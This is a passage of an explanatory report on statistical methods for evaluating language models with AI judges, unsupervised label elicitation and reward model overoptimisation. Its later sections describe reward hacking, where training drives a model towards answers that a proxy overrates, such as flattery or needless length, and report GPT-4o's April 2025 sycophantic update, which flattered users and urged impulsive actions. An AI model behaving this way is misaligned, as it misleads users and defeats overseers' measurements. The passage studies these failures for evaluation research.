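In the worked example, this gives 0.36/0.45, or 80%, which is correct. But the developer has to estimate p and q from human labels, and dividing by 0.45 more than doubles any error in the numerator. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates for good-or-bad verdicts when there is plenty of data. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected judge's advantage over human labels alone is largest when the true score is near one half.

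With the error-rate method, a developer can safely measure p and q once and reuse them for every model only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on all of them. Suppose the developer uses the p and q from the worked example to correct the score of a second model, whose true score is 82%. The judge approves 80% of this model's good answers and 25% of its bad ones, so it approves about 70% of them overall. The correction turns that into 67%, which makes the second model look 13 points worse than the first when it is two points better.

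Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the exam MMLU-Pro. The quantity p + q − 1 is 0 for a judge that provides no information and 1 for a perfect judge. For one judge, Mistral Large, it was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Sharing human labels between the models could produce a confident estimate that ranked the worse model higher. Fiedler recommends first measuring the judge separately on each model's answers, which uses some of the labels that sharing would save.

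A judge's error rates are useful for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a judge flags 80% of bad answers and 10% of good ones. The judge would flag 17% of the answers from a model exactly at the limit (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1), so a model passes only if the judge flags clearly fewer.

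The required margin depends mostly on the number of human labels. With 10,000 judge verdicts and 200 human labels, 20 of them on bad answers, a developer who wants to keep the chance of passing an unsafe model to 5% must lower the cut-off from 17% to about 13%. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the cut-off would be about 16%. Feng and colleagues call the loss from not knowing these rates exactly the "oracle gap", and more judge verdicts would barely reduce it.

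In this example, the developer would do better to ignore the judge. With the judge, a model would need a true failure rate of just under 5% to have an even chance of passing, compared with 6.5% in a test that used only the 200 human labels. With a better judge, which flagged 90% of bad answers and 2% of good ones, the rate would be about 7.8%. Feng and colleagues derive a general condition for when the judge helps. They also found that versions of prediction-powered inference usually detected safe models more often than their own test did, but the developer can use their test to see which of the judge's errors are causing problems.

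With few human labels, estimates of a judge's error rates can be badly wrong. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use the labels to work out a plausible range for each error rate, then choose the failure rate and error rates within those ranges that best fit all the data. This can introduce some bias but makes the estimate vary less. The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods. Grouping answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce, but they are too small to remove the need for those labels.

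### Comparing two models

Developers often want to know which of two models is better, and by how much. A judge is useful for this if it tracks the difference between the models' human scores on each prompt. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that with plenty of automatic scores, the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic differences. A correlation of 0.6 would save about 36% of the labels. Because the correlation is squared, even a judge that consistently prefers the worse translation can save labels.

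They tested this on six sets of machine translations that people had already scored. With scores only from GEMBA, a judge based on a language model, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Adding human labels raised that rate to nearly 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than with human labels alone.

A developer can also save labels without a judge by testing both models on the same texts, since a difficult text tends to lower both scores and its effect cancels out in the difference between them. On three of the six datasets, using different texts for the two models more than doubled the variance of the human-only estimate. On those datasets, using the same texts therefore helped at least as much as a judge that doubles the value of each label.

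### Planning how many labels to collect

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns these results into a way to plan a study. If a study without a judge would need n* human reviews, then with N judge ratings it needs

$$n=\frac{N}{1+\dfrac{N/n^{*}-1}{1-\rho^2}}$$

Suppose n* is 200 and N is 2,000. The study then needs 65 human reviews if ρ² is 0.7, about 105 if it is 0.5, and about 167 if it is 0.18, as in the worked example. More judge ratings help less and less, because n cannot fall below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 reviews when ρ² is 0.7. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) reached a similar rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* and published online calculators for it.

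Kim also suggests asking people to review more of the answers that the judge handles badly. This could suit open-ended tasks, where a judge's reliability can vary widely. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities, on a version of the kappa scale. But directing reviews this way saved at most 12.9%, even when the judge was very good on one group of answers and very poor on the other, and barely 2% when the gap was moderate.

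*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) used simulations to find out when a judge is worth using. With ρ² at 0.4, adding the judge was about as useful as having one and a half times as many human labels. Below 0.2, the judge helped very little. The judge in the worked example has a ρ² just below 0.2, even though it agrees with people 80% of the time. A ρ² of 0.4 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. None of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench reached that kappa, although disagreements about ties probably lowered their scores.

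Arawjo also found that a high agreement score does not make it safe to skip the correction. When judges rated answers on a numerical scale, tests on uncorrected ratings were most likely to find false differences when several common measures of agreement were between 0.8 and 0.9. One likely explanation is that such a judge adds little random noise, so even a small, consistent bias looks like a real difference. For good-or-bad verdicts, higher kappas reduced the risk, but in one simulation with a kappa of 0.81, about 37% of tests still found a false difference, compared with the intended 5%.

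Arawjo recommends collecting at least 30 human labels on randomly chosen answers for each model or condition. The developer should not use those labels to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then look more accurate on those answers than it is on others.

To use Kim's formula, a developer needs to estimate how closely the judge's scores track people's, which also takes human labels. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of labels by selecting which answers people judge. It draws 20 random subsets of the answers and picks the one where the judge's agreement with other language models is closest to its agreement with them on the whole collection. This needed 32.5% fewer human labels than a random choice. The chosen subset is not a random sample, so a developer would still need a labelled random sample to correct the judge's scores.

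Most of these methods also assume that the developer decides in advance which answers people will label and how many. In Arena, however, earlier votes affect which models are shown next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the correction to rankings built from such votes. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) lets a developer use the judge's verdicts to decide which answers people should check, and stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. With ordinary confidence intervals, stopping early because of the results can make the stated margin of error too small.

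## What can be learned with no human labels

All the corrections described so far need some human labels. A developer may have none, perhaps because experts are too expensive or a new model has just come out. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) work out when a judge model's scores are enough to rank other models correctly, even if nobody knows how accurate the judge is.

### Ranking models with an unknown judge

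Suppose the judge calls each answer good or bad. It passes a share p of the truly good answers and a share f of the bad ones. If a share b of a model's answers are good, the share that the judge passes is

$$m=f+(p-f)\,b$$

Whenever p is greater than f, m rises with b, so the model with more good answers gets the higher score. The developer can therefore rank the models without knowing p or f, although the error rates and the true scores are still not identifiable.

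Suppose a judge passes 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. A model that gives good answers 50% of the time scores 55%, and one that gives good answers 60% of the time scores 60%. The scores rank the two models correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from ten points to five.

This works only if p and f are the same for every model. Suppose the judge favors the weaker model's style and passes 85% of its good answers and 40% of its bad ones. That model then scores 62.5%, ahead of the stronger model's 60%. The developer couldn't detect the bias from the scores, because a judge that treated both models alike would give the same scores to models whose answers were good 65% and 60% of the time.

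Vossler and colleagues prove that the ranking is still identifiable if each judge treats only its own answers differently, provided there are at least two judges and four models. This assumption allows for self-preference, but not for a judge that favours one rival's style over another's. It also doesn't allow for a judge being much less accurate on one model's answers than on another's, a difference that Fiedler found.

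### Three or more grades

The guarantee disappears if the judge uses three or more grades, even if it treats every model alike. Suppose it grades answers as poor (1), acceptable (2) or excellent (3):

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share that the judge grades 1, 2 and 3 | 50%, 40%, 10% | 60%, 10%, 30% |
| True average grade if the judge is always right | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| True average grade if the judge marks half of all acceptable answers as poor | 2.0 | 1.8 |

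B is better if the judge is always right, but if the judge is too harsh on acceptable answers, 80% of A's answers are acceptable and A is better. Both explanations fit the judge's grades exactly, so having the judge grade more answers would not help the developer tell which explanation is correct.

The developer could instead have the judge give good-or-bad verdicts. This would restore the guarantee, but the ranking would not distinguish acceptable answers from excellent ones. The developer could also assume something about the judge, for instance that it rarely rates an acceptable answer as poor.

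### Which rankings held up

Vossler and colleagues tested how much real rankings depend on the assumption that the judge treats every model alike. They estimated each ranking under that assumption, then let the judge's behaviour differ increasingly between models. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, deliberately chosen as imperfect judges, graded 19 models on two multiple-choice exams (GPQA and MMLU Pro) and olympiad mathematics problems (Omni-MATH). For MT-Bench and SummEval, a test of summaries, the researchers used existing verdicts.

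| Benchmark | Correlation between the original ranking and the one that allowed most variation | Correlation between the full method's ranking and the true one |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Above 0.95 | 1.00 |
| GPQA | Above 0.95 | 0.92 |
| SummEval | Above 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| MMLU Pro | 0.77 | 0.94 |

The true rankings came from answer keys for the exams and human scores for MT-Bench and SummEval. For Omni-MATH, they came from judge models that had seen reference solutions, so those rankings may contain errors.

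Rankings were most stable when the models differed clearly. On MT-Bench the models fell into distinct tiers, while on Omni-MATH they were so close together that small changes in the assumptions about the judge could reorder them. A ranking that is sensitive to these assumptions can still be right, as the MMLU Pro result shows. A developer can use the analysis to see how much a ranking depends on an assumption about the judge, but needs correct labels to check the assumption.

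Ordinary 95% intervals account only for the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of questions. They contained a model's true rank 56% of the time on GPQA and 37% on Omni-MATH. When the researchers also accounted for uncertainty about the judges, these figures rose to 89% and 74%.

### Testing a judge for contradictions

A developer can also look for a judge's mistakes without an answer key. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of those verdicts must be wrong, assuming the answers have a true order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a set of tests built on this idea. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts per question.

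SAGE measures how often a verdict fails to reverse when the answers swap places, and how many of the 30 verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. The six answers come from models of very different ability in the easy version, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard version.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the thirteen judges tested. Its verdicts were inconsistent for 7% of pairs in the easy version and 25% in the hard one, compared with 14% and 44% for GPT-5-Chat. When the judge wrote one rubric for each question and used it for every pair, inconsistency between the two orders fell by 16.1%, apparently because the judge had been changing its criteria from pair to pair.

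These tests can also put a lower limit on a judge's errors. On the hard questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have needed to change about 4.1 of its 30 verdicts to be consistent, so if the answers had a true order, at least 14% of its verdicts were wrong. But a judge that always preferred the longer answer would hardly ever contradict itself, so its lower limit would be close to zero even if people disagreed with many of its verdicts.

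Among the thirteen judges, those that were more consistent between orders tended to be more accurate. Inconsistency had a correlation with error rates of 0.80 on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark with human labels, and 0.89 on RewardBench 2. The researchers needed existing labels to learn this, and a new judge with a consistent bias might not follow the pattern.

The researchers also gave a sample of the questions to 20 graduate students, whose verdicts were inconsistent for 33% of the hard pairs. The researchers took this as evidence that human labels are an unreliable standard. But different students saw the two orders of each pair, so the figure includes differences in taste between students. In the earlier example of three condolence letters, a judge that perfectly reported the majority verdicts would fail a consistency test, because those verdicts are circular.

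### Agreement between judges

Comparing several judges could expose errors that one judge makes consistently. One way to compare them is peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published in 2005 to reward honest reviews when nobody can check them. It scores each report by how well it helps predict someone else's report on the same item.

Rewarding simple agreement would encourage everyone to call everything good. A later version, by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh (2013), deals with this by subtracting how often two reports agree when they are about different items:

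$$\text{score}=P(\text{agree on the same answer})-P(\text{agree on different answers})$$

Suppose half of all answers are good, and two judges each pass 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, making their mistakes independently. They give the same verdict 63% of the time when judging the same answer and 50.5% of the time when judging two different answers. The score is the difference, 12.5 points. A judge that passed everything would score zero.

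Suppose two judges ignore quality and pass only long answers, which make up half of all answers. Their verdicts always match when they judge the same answer and match half the time when they judge different answers, so they score 50 points, four times as much as the judges that considered quality. Peer prediction can therefore detect a lazy judge, but it rewards a bias that judges share. Language models often learn from similar text, so shared biases are likely.

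Agreement can still help a developer decide which judges to have experts check. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, compared three judges that run on local computers with two commercial ones, using feedback from an AI coach for dental hygiene students. On six of seven measures, they found no clear difference between how closely two of the local judges agreed with the commercial judges and how closely the commercial judges agreed with each other. The screening also caught truncated answers and a commercial judge that flagged fabrications no other judge flagged. But DeShong and colleagues warn that judges can agree and still be wrong, and they propose a final comparison with dental hygiene experts, which they have not yet carried out.

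### Simulated users and raters

The coach's students were also simulated. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 scenarios, including the students' messages and example replies from the coach, and the researchers set aside 200 for testing. Simulated users cost little, can cover rare situations and involve no patients' records. The scenarios still draw on human information through the text Claude learned from and the researchers' choice of ten subjects, but no dental hygiene expert had checked them.

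A coach could do well with simulated students and worse with real ones. Suppose it gives good feedback on 90% of clear messages and 50% of vague ones. If 10% of the simulated messages are vague, it scores 86%. If 40% of real students' messages are vague, it scores 74% with them. Comparing the simulated messages with a sample of real ones could reveal that real students write vague messages more often, without anybody labelling the feedback.

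A developer can also simulate the raters, either by telling a language model to answer as a particular kind of user or by using a reward model trained on earlier preference data. The simulated ratings are predictions of what people would choose. If these predictions are less accurate for low-income students than for others, the developer won't discover this by asking the simulated students about Pell Grants.

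### Reusing old preferences

Earlier preference data can help rank new models even if nobody labels their answers. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) do this by testing how well each model judges other models' answers. They expected a model that recognises good answers to write good ones too.

The researchers first had GPT-4o compare answers by 15 models with those of a baseline model. They showed it each pair in both orders and discarded the comparisons in which its verdict changed with the order, which were more than half. Each of the 15 models then judged the remaining pairs and was scored on its agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa. On Arena-Hard, a set of mostly technical prompts, the ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking by GPT-4o's verdicts on the models' own answers. On the more open-ended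 prompts of AlpacaEval, the correlation was 0.84.

The resulting benchmark, AlignEval, can rank a new model without anyone looking at its answers. Liu and colleagues combined it with IFEval, which uses programs to check whether models follow instructions. The combined ranking of 23 models had a 0.94 correlation with Chatbot Arena's. The method still relies on people for the Arena votes that show it works and for any human labels used as the correct verdicts.

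AlignEval relies on a pattern across models, that those that judge well also tend to write well, which may not hold for each one. A developer could raise a model's score by training it to judge better without improving what it writes. If GPT-4o's verdicts count as correct, a model with better judgment than GPT-4o loses points whenever it rightly disagrees.

Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, instead give new weights to the questions in old benchmarks. Most benchmarks count each question equally. Their method, BenchAlign, gives model i the score

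$$s_i=\sum_{m}w_m x_{i,m}$$

where x_{i,m} is the model's result on question m. It chooses the weights w_m so that preferred models tend to get higher scores, using the same curve as Bradley–Terry. A question counts for more if success on it tends to go with being preferred.

The researchers used results from 4,364 models on 21,065 questions. They had no human ranking of so many models, so they simulated one with reward models. In one test, they learned the benchmark weights from models with fewer than 70 billion parameters and used them to rank larger ones. Judged against one reward model's helpfulness ranking, the weighted benchmark ordered 78% of model pairs correctly, compared with 54% without weights. Judged against another's, it ordered 62% correctly, no better than the best single task from the original benchmarks.

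BenchAlign needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well. Some groups of 20 models or fewer would have been enough, but Gutierrez and colleagues found these groups only by trying many and checking the results. They acknowledge that a developer with a reliable preference ranking may not need a new benchmark. Reweighting would be most useful for ranking future models, as long as people's preferences stayed the same.

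### Training on labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that developers can do without human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, they trained models on labels the models had generated themselves and compared the results with those from training on human labels and answer keys.

They started with pretrained models, which had learned to predict text but had no training as chatbots. Such a model may already have a concept of helpfulness from all the text it has seen. The researchers looked for a set of labels that fit one such concept, by maximising

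$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_{i}\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)-I(D)$$

D is the set of labelled examples, x_i is an example and y_i is its label. The sum is higher when the model can predict each label confidently from all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as calling A better than B and B better than A, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, the search could give every example the same label.

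Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the method, Internal Coherence Maximization, builds up a set gradually.

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.

2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the labels so far. Then fix any contradictions.

3. Keep the change if it raises U(D). Sometimes keep it even if it doesn't, but less often as the search goes on.

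4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then train the model on the finished labels.

Suppose one statement says that honesty is more harmless than lying, and another that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. Given that the first is labelled true, the model will predict that the second is true too, so labelling both true scores highly.

The researchers measured how accurate the trained models were on new examples:

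| Task | Model's own labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem right? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

Five human annotators were right about the blog posts only 60% of the time. Training on their labels would have limited the model, which had evidently used clues that they missed. Human labels can therefore be worse than no labels when a question has a correct answer that people are bad at finding.

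The Alpaca task is closest to measuring preferences. Its training data had one human label per pair, while the test used the majority verdict of four people. One person's label is a noisy guide to a majority's preference, so the model's more consistent labels could have an advantage. The result shows that a developer may not need to buy cheap labels of this kind, but it doesn't show whether the method could beat several careful labels per pair. The evidence that the method worked still came from human labels, those of the four people in the test.

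Wen and colleagues then trained a chatbot from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They generated labels for 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on them and used it to train the chatbot. They trained a second chatbot with a reward model based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two did equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and programming.

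Another reward model, the one Anthropic had used for Claude 4 Opus, evaluated both chatbots. The experiment would be more convincing if people had compared them, since both might have weaknesses that a reward model misses. An earlier account, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, reported that a similar chatbot based on Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart.

The researchers also designed a test that the method should fail. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing. It can find a concept that the model already associates with the question, but not a personal taste that nobody has described to the model.

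Wen and colleagues still see a role for people, who would write down the principles a chatbot should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended.

### What later tests found

Much of the gain came from simpler steps. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that showing models a few examples with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the improvement from many correctly labeled examples. These examples showed the model the task's format and subject. Feeding the model's own predictions back in as examples and removing contradictions raised the recovery to between 83% and 100%.

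The advantage of correct labels grew with more data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, accuracy with correct labels rose by about ten points. Their unsupervised methods improved less, usually not at all, and some fell almost to chance. A likely explanation is that small training sets mostly bring out abilities a model already has, while large ones can add new ones. They didn't test Wen and colleagues' full method on the larger training set.

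They also had trouble reproducing the original results. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the generated labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the method had finished 256 examples. A developer without correct labels would not know to stop at the peak. The TruthfulQA result also relied on correct labels, because the rule for removing contradictions used them to determine which answers belonged together.

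In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of related methods, though not the full method, under harder conditions. Almost all of these methods labelled statements from a fact-checking website by their political leaning, even when prompted to judge whether they were true. On maths problems, adding a character who agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten points.

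The methods were also too confident about questions with no correct answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims about what is right or wrong, the methods were nearly as confident about the claims as about the maths. A developer who used such a method to label open-ended answers might therefore get confident judgements on matters of taste and not realise that people disagree.

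Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, got better results on moral questions. They used Wen and colleagues' method with four models and compared the resulting labels with crowdsourced human judgments. On everyday questions, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, the labels were at least 81% accurate for every model.

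On a second benchmark, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian questions. For the utilitarian questions, which are the closest to questions about preferences, the model had to judge which of two experiences was more pleasant, such as making a younger brother giggle during hide and seek or tiring him out enough for a nap. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak result to the difficulty of weighing consequences.

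The benchmark's creators used English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain and discarded items on which they disagreed. High accuracy shows that the models had learned moral views that these people largely shared, but it provides little evidence about questions that divide people or about the views of people elsewhere.

### New labels and human information

All of these methods need some human information. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) points out that in methods like Wen and colleagues', the search for coherent labels is unsupervised, but the full training pipeline is semi-supervised. It also proves that such self-improvement works when the pretrained model already approximates whatever produced the data well.

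In the Claude experiment, the researchers needed no new labels for the 5,000 pairs because the model and the instruction already contained so much human information. People had written much of the text from which the model learned what "helpful" means, and the researchers told it to look for answers that were more helpful, harmless and honest.

This is most likely to be enough for preferences that are widespread and well documented, such as the preference for a polite answer over a rude one. It can't be enough if two groups of users want different things and nothing available to the model distinguishes them, because the model must predict the same preferences for both. A developer could fix this by describing what each group wants in the prompt, but would have to learn that from the groups themselves.

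Preferences can also change after people record them, as when Arena's voters became harder to please. A newer language model might predict the change from complaints people had posted online. The developer would then need no new labels, but only because users had already said what they thought.

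## Training a model against a substitute for human judgment

Reward models, judge models and reweighted benchmarks are all proxies for human judgment. A developer who only uses a proxy to measure a finished model has to allow for the proxy's errors. Those errors matter more when the model is trained on the proxy, because training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers, including some that score highly only because the proxy is wrong about them. Researchers call it overoptimisation when a model is trained so hard on a proxy that the proxy's score keeps rising while people's preference for the answers falls.

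### An accurate proxy that picks the worst answer

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt. Their true quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Before training, the model gives each of the first two answers 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. The proxy's score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, such as flattery. The third answer has far more of this feature, so the proxy scores it highest, at 0.64, compared with 0.62 for the first and 0.48 for the second.

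This proxy would pass a routine check. If a developer drew pairs of different answers from the untrained model and asked perfect raters which answer in each pair was better, the proxy would agree with the raters 92% of the time, because nearly all the pairs would consist of the first two answers.

Training then makes high-scoring answers more common. With the kind of penalised training that produced InstructGPT, the best model gives each answer y with a probability that follows

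$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where r is the proxy score, π_ref is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty, as before. A smaller β means harder optimisation:

| Penalty β | Share of first, second and third answers | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77%, 19%, 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
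| 0.04 | 91%, 3%, 6% | 0.617 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 77%, 0%, 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31%, 0%, 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, the model mostly replaces the second answer with the first, and true quality rises. Later, it replaces the first answer with the third, and true quality falls well below its starting level. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the proxy score would see no reason to stop training.

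A real model can give far more than three answers, so there can be more rare ones that the proxy overrates. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain that training pushes a model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the proxy's training data, where the proxy's scores are least reliable. Using a judge model to supply the labels doesn't avoid this, because the proxy then misses whatever the judge misses.

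### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring overoptimisation with human raters would take a very large number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It was a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, and the researchers treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the labels to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

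They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In Gans's example, picking the best of 4 answers would raise average true quality to about 0.84, but picking the best of 100 would lower it to about 0.47, because a sample that large usually includes the third answer.

To compare amounts of optimisation, the researchers measured how far the model had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence. This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. When training in Gans's example takes the third answer from 2% to 100%, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found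 that these curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

R is the improvement over the starting model. The numbers a and b come from fitting the curve to the data, and they differ between the two methods and between proxies. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Once a curve falls below zero, the results are worse than the starting model's. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

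Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy was hardly better than chance. Going over the same labels four times did not help, but four times as many labels helped substantially. A larger language model gained less from the training than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Random errors in the proxy are not enough to explain why the gold score falls. Suppose true quality and the proxy's error are unrelated and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Answers that score 2 points above the mean on the proxy will then average 1 point above the mean in true quality. The developer gets only half the improvement shown by the proxy score, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If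 longer answers were always better in those data, the proxy may give a high score even to an extremely long answer. The researchers had seen trained models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

Penalising length may not be enough to prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality, the curve that describes overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for length during training did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

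### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of collecting more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. In their theory, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. If the developer has M comparisons and limits the KL divergence to K, the average improvement can't exceed

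$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

A set of M comparisons provides information about at most 2M answers. If a fraction p of these are relevant to a given prompt, that leaves about 2pM. The best of m draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ is roughly σ√(2 ln m) above average, which grows very slowly with m. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 25%. The formula also suggests that ten times as many labels justify raising K, the limit on how far the model may move, by only about 2.3.

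To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to Arena prompts. For each number of comparisons, M, they recorded the highest gold score the proxy reached by picking from up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

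A curve based on ln M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the researchers added realistic noise to the labels. Without noise, √(ln M) fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the finding that each additional label helps much less than the one before.

These experiments used no human labels, and the researchers chose or reweighted answers from an unchanged language model instead of training one. The formula also gives an upper bound, which a developer with a poor proxy may never come close to.

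### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a perfect prediction of people's ratings can be a poor training target if the ratings themselves are flawed. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's flagship model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

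OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings had probably added to the sycophancy because they can favour agreeable answers.

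Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those that examined behaviour. These evaluations use fixed collections of test material. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users. Their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it suggested that they liked it.

Some of the expert testers who talk to each OpenAI model before launch said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style, and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's pre-launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. The company had to choose between the testers' unease and the good results. It launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

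The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before general release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

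A thumbs-up is a human label, but it is still a proxy for what the user will think later. Someone who announces that she is quitting her job may give a thumbs-up to a reply that calls her brave, then wish a month later that she had been asked about her savings. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments could not capture this problem, because their gold model's scores were correct by definition. The A/B test was also poorly suited to finding it, because the test relied partly on the thumbs-up ratings that the new training had rewarded.

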